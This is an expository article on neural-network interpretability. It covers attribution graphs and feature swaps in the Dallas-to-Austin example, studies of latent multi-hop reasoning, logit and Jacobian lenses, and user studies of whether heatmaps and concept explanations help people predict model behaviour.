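JumpReLU passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives 0. An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of a single MLP block, but here each feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. The prediction for layer k therefore adds up contributions from all layers so far:

ŷₖ = Σⱼ≤ₖ Dⱼₖ aⱼ

Eₖ and Dⱼₖ are learned tables of weights. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for active features. Without the connections across layers, a concept that persists through ten layers might need ten features that do much the same thing, which would clutter the graph.

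The replacement model is the original model with every MLP block replaced by these predictions. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next word as the original in 50% of cases. To exclude easy words, Ameisen and colleagues measured this only on words that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

Fifty per cent agreement is too low for explaining individual answers, so they build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. The local model adds error nodes that supply the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the true MLP output. It also freezes the attention weights and layer-normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. With these changes, it reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt.

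With those parts frozen, features affect one another linearly. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention. This is gradient times input for hidden features, with the difficult nonlinear parts treated as constants, much as in relevance patching. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

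Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 1.2 and receives 1.5 from "Texas", 0.8 from a feature that promotes capitals, and 0.2 from "Dallas". The sum is 2.5, so the "Austin" feature is active. Without "Texas" the sum is 1.0 and the "Austin" feature switches off, although "Texas" supplied only 60% of the total. Without the capitals feature the sum is 1.7 and the "Austin" feature stays on. An edge weight is therefore a feature's share of the activation on this prompt, and removing that feature can have a larger effect than its share suggests.

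The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so a person groups features with related meanings and similar roles into "supernodes".

The local model can match the original's output without working the same way, so the graph is a hypothesis. Researchers test it by changing features in the original model.

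### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin" with 98% probability.

The "Texas" supernode contains several features that respond to different Texan subjects, including one that responds to the state's law and government. None is specific to Dallas or Austin. The group for the word "capital" includes features that respond to the same idea in other languages. Of two further groups, one promotes the names of capitals in general and the other promotes "Austin".

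*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes these routes through the graph:

- "Dallas", with some help from "state", activates "Texas".
- "Capital" activates the group that promotes capitals.
- "Texas" and the capitals group both promote "Austin", directly and through the features for that word.
- "Dallas" also promotes "Austin" by a shortcut that skips "Texas".

On this prompt, the model therefore appears to use a two-step route and a direct association at the same time.

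To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal value and reran the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left the capitals group largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the capitals group made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The most convincing test replaces the model's "Texas" features with features for another place, while the prompt still mentions Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found the replacement features by tracing similar prompts, such as one about the state containing Oakland. They then set the "Texas" features to −2 times their normal value and activated the new ones at the strength shown.

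| Place in the source prompt | Features added | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These results are strong evidence that later parts of the model can take a place from this position and find its capital. A stored link from "Dallas" to "Austin" could not produce "Sacramento" in this way. Places other than US states needed a much stronger intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these places fit the circuit less naturally.

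The swaps are less informative about how much the two-step route normally contributes. Setting "Texas" to −2 times its value does more than remove it, because features that usually promote "Austin" then suppress "Austin" instead. The shortcut from "Dallas" might therefore look weak in this test even if it contributed a lot to the original answer. Setting "Texas" to zero and adding nothing in its place would measure the shortcut better.

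Scores for the words in the prompt couldn't have led to this conclusion, because "capital" and "Dallas" would score high whether the model used the two-step route or the shortcut. Changing the prompt doesn't help much either. If "Oakland" replaces "Dallas", a model that has memorised a table of cities and state capitals and a model that first works out the state will both answer "Sacramento". Swapping the state inside the model can distinguish them because the city in the prompt stays the same.

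*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) traces the same question in an open model, Gemma-2-2B, using a public transcoder with about 2.5 million features. To check what the features mean, it runs four or five similar prompts with the places and other concepts changed, which helps guard against labels that fit only one sentence.

*ADAG* (2026) groups and labels features automatically, and its results for Llama 3.1 8B are less clear. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", at 93.4% probability. This is consistent with the model identifying the state but not taking the second step to its capital. Steering a group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" as the top answer at 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" at 22.1%. Because that group combines the city and the state, the result doesn't show whether the model used the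 two-step route or the shortcut. Many other groups concerned different states and hardly affected the answer.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Even in those cases, the diagrams show only a small part of what the model does, and people chose how to simplify them.

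Error nodes are one reason for failure. They have no incoming edges and nobody can interpret them, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. If much of the influence on an answer comes from error nodes, the graph shows that something is missing but not what it is.

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes the acronym "NDAG" for "The National Digital Analytics Group" when the prompt already supplies the N. "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. Like relevance patching, an attribution graph would therefore miss the main effect of the S-inhibition heads in the circuit for "Mary" and "John".

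The intervention tests also have a limit. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects on features before that layer match the direct effects in the graph. That match is therefore not evidence that the graph is correct. They regard changes in the model's actual answer as the most important check, so the swaps are stronger evidence than the percentages on the edges.

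The researchers call their cases existence proofs. One well-tested case is enough to refute the claim that language models never work out an intermediate answer internally. It can also show that a particular concept, such as "Texas", affects the output on a particular prompt. It can't show how often models work out intermediate answers. If tracing succeeded on 25% of the prompts they tried, and every successful graph showed a two-step route, the share of those prompts that use one could still be anywhere between 25% and 100%. The successes are also unlikely to be a random sample, because prompts with orderly intermediate steps are probably easier to trace.

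### Two-step questions over many prompts

To estimate how common hidden two-step reasoning is, researchers need many prompts and a test that they can run automatically. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used questions such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The intermediate answer, which they call the bridge entity, is Stevie Wonder. They tested the two steps separately:

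1. Change the prompt so that it refers indirectly to Stevie Wonder instead of to someone else. Does the model's internal recall of "Stevie Wonder" rise?
2. Increase that recall. Does the model then make better use of what it knows about Stevie Wonder's mother?

For some kinds of question, more than 80% of prompts passed both tests, compared with the roughly 25% expected if recall and its effect had risen or fallen independently and at random. Averaged across all kinds of question, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models did better only on the first step.

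A model can also answer such a question correctly through a shortcut, like the one from "Dallas" to "Austin". *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tries to exclude shortcuts and reports how often models combine facts successfully. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in only 6.1% of cases when it had to answer without writing out the intermediate step, even though the prompt told it to identify the bridge entity internally. Models did far better when they could write out their reasoning, and 96% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's remaining failures came from writing the wrong bridge entity.

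One explanation, which the paper takes from Biran and colleagues (2024), is that the intermediate answer can appear too late. Suppose a model looks up state capitals in layers 10 to 20 but doesn't arrive at "Texas" until layer 25. A probe could then find "Texas", but the layers that would use it have already run. If the model writes "Texas", the word goes back in at the first layer and the capital lookup can work normally. Biran and colleagues also found cases where the intermediate answer didn't appear at all.

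Later models answer more of these questions without written reasoning, but the percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies used different questions. Redwood Research tested Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 with and without irrelevant filler, a count from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two steps, no filler | Two steps, filler | Three steps, no filler | Three steps, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
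| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The filler gives the model extra token positions to compute with, but no extra layers. Each layer can read only what earlier layers produced at earlier tokens, so filler can't carry "Texas" from layer 25 back to layer 10. It may help by letting the model look up more facts in parallel. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Redwood Research instead started the model's answer for it and counted any response containing reasoning as wrong.

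These scores measure behaviour, so they don't show whether a model used an intermediate answer on any given question. They are still a reason not to generalise from the Dallas example, because a model may have a clean two-step route for states and their capitals and still fail to combine two facts that rarely appear together in its training data.

### Decoding the intermediate step with a lens

A cheaper way to look for "Texas" is to translate the residual stream into words at every layer. The logit lens does this by treating an intermediate vector as if it were the final one:

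logit lens(hₖ) = softmax(U · norm(hₖ))

Here U is the table that turns the last layer's vector into a score for each word, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If "Texas" ranks high halfway through the network and "Austin" ranks high at the end, the model may have computed the state first. The tuned lens adds a translation step that researchers train for each layer.

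The logit lens assumes that all layers represent a word in the same direction, which often fails in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the vector at one token changes the final vectors at that token and all later ones. They average these slopes over 1,000 prompts, which gives one table Jₖ per layer, and insert it before the word scores:

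Jacobian lens(hₖ) = softmax(U · norm(Jₖ hₖ))

For example, suppose an early layer stores "Texas" as two numbers, (1, 0), later layers add the first number to the second, and the final layer scores the word "Texas" by the second number alone. The logit lens scores (1, 0) directly, so it gives "Texas" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens first applies Jₖ, which turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) as the later layers do, so it gives a score of 1.

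Averaging over prompts is meant to find what a vector generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, regardless of its effect in any one context. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" while the model was counting, though neither word is in the prompt or the answer. But averaging makes the lens miss any direction that promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half, because its average effect is zero.

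The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. According to Barez and colleagues, its results are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the earliest layers its results are mostly noise, and in the last ones they are mainly predictions of the next word.

A word that the lens reads out may have no effect on the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses the lens to study how models carry digits when adding, and states that the lens's readouts are not evidence that the model uses the information. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues measure how strongly a vector points along the lens directions for two words, swap the two values, and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. Someone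 could swap "Texas" and "California" this way on the Dallas prompt without training a transcoder.

Anthropic reports that the representations found by the lens affect answers to tasks with several steps. Once "France" is active, for example, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. This helps address whether an intermediate concept is tied to one use or available for many, which the Dallas swaps leave open. When the researchers suppressed these representations as a group, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but did worse on more complex internal reasoning. These results broadly fit a model that uses intermediate concepts mainly when it has to combine information. Anthropic was studying its own models, so independent tests on open models would strengthen the evidence considerably.

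In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) examine why the method works. They describe the lens as the best linear approximation of what later layers do near a given vector, averaged over the outputs that might follow. They also propose a change that, they report, makes the lens considerably better at finding the correct intermediate concepts. Any linear approximation can fail where later layers respond nonlinearly, so a missing word is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

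### When training produces composed structure

None of these methods explains why one network builds a concept from reusable parts and another doesn't. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull or an apple. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour.

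Their starting point was Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The networks that generate these pictures are sparse and have orderly intermediate features, such as symmetrical ones. Earlier work had shown that ordinary training can produce networks that reproduce the same pictures almost exactly but have fragmented, tangled features. Each such pair of networks is a trained counterpart of Networks A and B, with nearly the same output but different internal structure.

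Do and colleagues found that the wiring made a large difference. When they kept the evolved wiring and retrained most of the weights, some of the orderly structure returned. They also recovered some of it from a fully connected network by repeatedly removing one of any two neurons that responded almost identically and then training further. In one case this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard pruning methods left the same number of weights but produced no comparable structure. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and the structure faded quickly in shallower or deeper networks.

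The compositional score behind these results is a less direct measure than its name suggests. Do and colleagues change one weight at a time and use a vision-language model to check whether the picture still shows the same object. The score is the share of weights for which it does. Weights that have no effect also count towards this share, so a network with 100 of them and 10 essential ones could score 0.91 no matter how tangled it was. Do and colleagues acknowledge the measure is imperfect but say it agrees with what they see in the feature maps.

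They also left out convolutional networks and transformers, because nobody has established what a composed solution would look like in those networks. Their results show that ordinary training can miss a composed solution even when one exists. But InceptionV1 was trained in the ordinary way, on a task with many more pictures and classes, and it learned separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dogs. The narrow range of suitable depths and wirings may therefore be particular to networks that only have to draw one picture.

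## What people learn from heatmaps and from concepts

People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a correct explanation. The tests in earlier sections mostly measure faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. Experiments with human subjects measure usefulness, or whether people who see an explanation do a task better than people who don't.

### Picture or caption?

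Kim and colleagues ran one such experiment when they introduced TCAV, which scores how consistently a network's output for a class responds to a concept. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a word written at the bottom. For one network, the word always named the class. For the other three, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the class name with some probability, up to 100%.

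To estimate what each network relied on, the researchers removed the captions and measured its accuracy. All four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs, but some relied more on the caption for cucumbers. The estimate is approximate because a network that normally uses both the picture and the caption could still do well without captions.

Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then judged two of these networks from heatmaps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each worker saw four pictures at a time, all from the same network, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The heatmaps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers were roughly as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of heatmap led to the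 right answer, the other kind didn't.

The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely followed the estimates for the same networks, but the original paper describes no test of people on those scores. In a later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar state that people were "almost always" right with TCAV scores, but they give no figures, so there is no measured result to compare with the 52%.

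Such a test would also favour TCAV, because TCAV users only have to pick the larger of two numbers labelled "picture" and "caption", while heatmap users have to add up thousands of pixels by eye. A fairer test would give heatmap users two totals as well, one for the caption area and one for the rest of the picture.

### Predicting a network's answers

If people understand a network, they should be able to predict its answers. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures (*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2020). For each picture, participants could study 12 similar ones and the network's results for them. Half the participants also saw heatmaps of those 12 pictures, made with layer-wise relevance propagation.

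The heatmap group was right 60.7% of the time and the other group 55.1% (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer over 14 pictures. The network predicted the animal in ten of the pictures, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so always answering "yes" would have scored 71%, higher than either group. Participants didn't know this proportion.

Both groups overestimated the network. They expected it to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in 43%. They correctly predicted its answer for 79% of the animals it found, but for only 37% of those it missed. Heatmaps are least informative for missed animals, because there is little evidence to mark.

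The heatmaps did change what people noticed. In the heatmap group, 84% of the features participants named were things a heatmap can mark, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% in the other group. Participants with heatmaps mentioned background and colour less often, which could be a disadvantage if the network's errors come from something without a location, such as poor contrast.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment with 1,150 participants. They first studied pictures with the network's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the network's answers for new pictures without heatmaps, so a heatmap couldn't give the answer away. One control group studied maps of whatever stands out in a picture, computed without the network, in case any map at all made people pay closer attention.

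There were three tasks, each with two possible answers:

- huskies and wolves, where the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass
- two kinds of leaf that non-experts find hard to tell apart
- ImageNet pictures, half of which the network had misclassified

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over three rounds. Each group had about 30 people.

| Seen while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
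|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map made without the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Every kind of heatmap helped with the first two tasks, and none helped with the third. Grad-CAM was by far the best for huskies and wolves but the worst for the ImageNet pictures. A likely reason is that snow and a husky are in different parts of the picture, so a map of locations separates them. When a network confuses two similar animals, it may use the face for either answer, so the heatmap is nearly the same for both.

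*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same experiment, concludes from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The control group did worse on two tasks but slightly better on leaves. With about 30 people per group, differences of two to four points are weak evidence either way.

### Genuine, spurious and random heatmaps

In many real uses, people see the network's answer and have to decide how much to trust it. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) had 1,058 participants, in groups of about 83, guess people's ages from photographs. Some groups saw a network's prediction, and some of these also saw a genuine, spurious or random heatmap. The genuine heatmaps came from integrated gradients on that network. The spurious ones came from another network, trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's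 age. The random ones marked spots near the edge of the photograph.

| Shown with the photograph | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and genuine heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction and spurious heatmap | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Prediction from "Pat", an AI with a name and a picture | 8.0 |

The network's prediction helped people, but none of the heatmaps made a statistically significant difference to how much it helped. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so a large benefit is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a real improvement of 0.4 years. The group introduced to the network as "Pat", which gave no information about how it worked, did as well as the group shown genuine heatmaps.

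Random heatmaps didn't significantly reduce how closely people followed the prediction either. When asked whether the explanations were easy to understand and reasonable, participants rated the genuine ones 5.4 out of 7 on average, the spurious ones 5.1 and the random ones 4.7. Some participants noticed that the random maps missed the face, but followed the predictions anyway because the ages seemed about right.

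### Tasks where heatmaps help

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps, including the experiments above. Of these, 47 compared heatmaps with no explanation. Benefits appeared in 55% of the 47, no effect in 70% and harm in 30%. The figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes, so they don't show how large or consistent the effects were. The results depended mainly on the task:

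| Task | Did heatmaps help? |
|---|---|
| Detecting that a network relies on a bias | Usually |
| Learning to tell similar categories apart | Yes, in the few studies that tried it |
| Understanding why a network confuses two similar classes | No |
| Classifying pictures, easy or hard | Rarely, and mostly in comparison with random guessing |

So heatmaps help when the useful information is a location that people wouldn't have found by themselves. In the age experiment, people already knew to look at the wrinkles. They didn't know how many years a wrinkle was worth, and a heatmap can't show that.

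Whether heatmaps help also depends on whether the network is right, but in opposite ways for two tasks. When people had to judge the network, heatmaps mostly helped with its errors. When they had to classify the picture themselves, heatmaps helped only if the network was right. In one medical study, heatmaps improved doctors' diagnoses when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients. Müller deliberately included studies of any quality, and only 53% of them reported statistical tests, so the table is useful for deciding where to try heatmaps but doesn't measure how much they help.

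### How many concepts can people handle?

Concept-based explanations would seem easier to use, because they name what the network responds to. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 125 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each explanation was a weighted sum of concepts. For example, a bed might add 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a coffee table might subtract 1.5.

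Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a picture, and the software added up the scores for each of four kinds of scene. Participants then predicted which scene the network would choose. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
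| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Concepts had little or no advantage over examples and took longer. If the four groups were about the same size, the difference between 64.8% and 60.0% has a standard error of roughly 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also favoured concept explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which ticking the right concepts led to the network's answer. For participants who were shown concepts, they calculated the predictions from the ticks, so anyone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. These participants' errors therefore came from failing to recognise concepts rather than from misunderstanding the network.

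Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, while existing methods often use hundreds. The limit reflects participants' preferences more than their performance, since recognition had already dropped by 15 points between 8 and 32 concepts.

A readable list of concepts can also suggest a composition that isn't in the network. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. A reader would assume that the network first detects these things and then combines them. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on an image network's activations and found that all five concepts were harder to predict than "bathroom". The network could still combine them, since several weak signals can add up to a strong one, but the result is a reason to test this before believing it.

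The concepts also depend on the labelled pictures used to find them. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons with two different collections of pictures, and 60 of the neurons received very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second.

### Heatmaps and concepts compared

Müller found 25 studies that compared ordinary heatmaps with extended versions or other kinds of explanation, and the ordinary heatmaps did worse in 76% of them. In a 2023 study, Fel and colleagues, who developed CRAFT, had participants predict a network's answers in the three kinds of task that Colin and colleagues had used. Heatmaps combined with example pictures of each concept helped participants more than heatmaps alone.

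This is encouraging for concepts, but the comparison is not very direct. Müller's category of concept-based explanations includes similar pictures and prototypes, which may not name any concept. In about half the publications she reviewed, researchers added the user study to a paper about a new technique, so they had an interest in the outcome. She also counts the caption experiment as evidence that adding concepts to heatmaps helps people, but Kim and colleagues reported testing people only on heatmaps.

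Concepts and heatmaps may work best together. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who had concept explanations and could intervene on the concepts were 75% accurate, while those who also had heatmaps were 81.7% accurate. The difference may be due to chance (p = 0.09, one-tailed). In the paper's study of laypeople, an accurate model improved results more than any explanation did.

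Kim and colleagues show what a concept can add for an expert by applying TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The TCAV score for one kind of aneurysm was fairly high for the mild grade, although doctors associate these aneurysms with a more severe grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell it to give these aneurysms less weight. A heatmap could have marked the aneurysms in one patient's eye, but it could not have shown that they mattered across the whole grade. Kim and colleagues consulted only one expert and had no comparison group.

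Comparisons also have to control for how explanations look. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether Grad-CAM maps matched an object in a picture. The answers depended on whether the same scores appeared as a mask, contour lines or a heatmap. People were also more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses the procedure by Colin and colleagues to compare three concept methods and draws boxes around the relevant regions for all three, which removes one difference in how the explanations look.

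### Naming features and exploring them

Recent studies of features, including those from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), often give people a different task, which is to recognise or name a feature.

| Study | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) | 21 at the start | Name the concepts of two SAE neurons from example pictures, then estimate how active the neurons are on other pictures |
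| *ConEx* (2026) | 58 | Match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates, and describe each candidate in one or two words |
| *FaCT* (2025) | 38 | Judge whether concepts are interpretable, from example pictures with or without heatmaps |

These tasks test whether people can tell what a feature responds to, which they need to know before they can use it. But someone can name a feature correctly without knowing what the network does with it. Heap and colleagues used automated descriptions to show that even a language model with random weights has features that are easy to describe. Estimating a feature's activity on new pictures is a stricter test than naming it, because a vague name gives poor estimates, but it still doesn't involve the network's output.

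Naming features by hand is also slow. Participants in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* took 25 minutes on average for two neurons. At that rate, one person would need more than 6,000 hours for an SAE with 30,000 features.

Other studies let people explore freely. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants had 30 minutes to study a news article classifier through its SAE features. They looked for features associated with a label such as "Sports" or with the classifier's mistakes. In *ConceptViz* (2025), 12 computer science students evaluated a tool for finding SAE features in language models. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) used mock-ups of heatmap, concept and prototype explanations with 24 participants. Mock-ups make it easier to control what people see, but what people learn from them can't be checked against a real network.

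Open-ended sessions like these can show how people work with features and where they get stuck. To find out whether people understand the network, a study would also need a test with right answers and a group that works without the features. The procedure by Colin and colleagues could provide both, and it isn't limited to images. Participants could study attribution graphs for some two-step questions, then predict how the model answers new ones after someone suppresses a feature such as "Texas".

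### When usefulness and faithfulness diverge

Colin and colleagues compared their results with the usual automated measures of faithfulness, such as the effect of removing the highest-scoring pixels. None of these measures predicted when a heatmap would help people. How complex a heatmap looked and how hard it was to tell what it highlighted better predicted where heatmaps would fail.

One reason is that people have to understand an explanation before they can use it. A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict the network's next answer. A simpler explanation may help more, even though it leaves things out.

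An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Suppose a network calls an animal a wolf whenever the lower half of the picture is bright, and in the test pictures the lower half is bright exactly when it shows snow. People who learn the rule "snow means wolf" will predict every answer correctly, although the network doesn't represent snow. Their score would drop only if the test included pictures with brightness but no snow, or snow but no brightness, such as a husky on pale sand or a wolf on snow at night.
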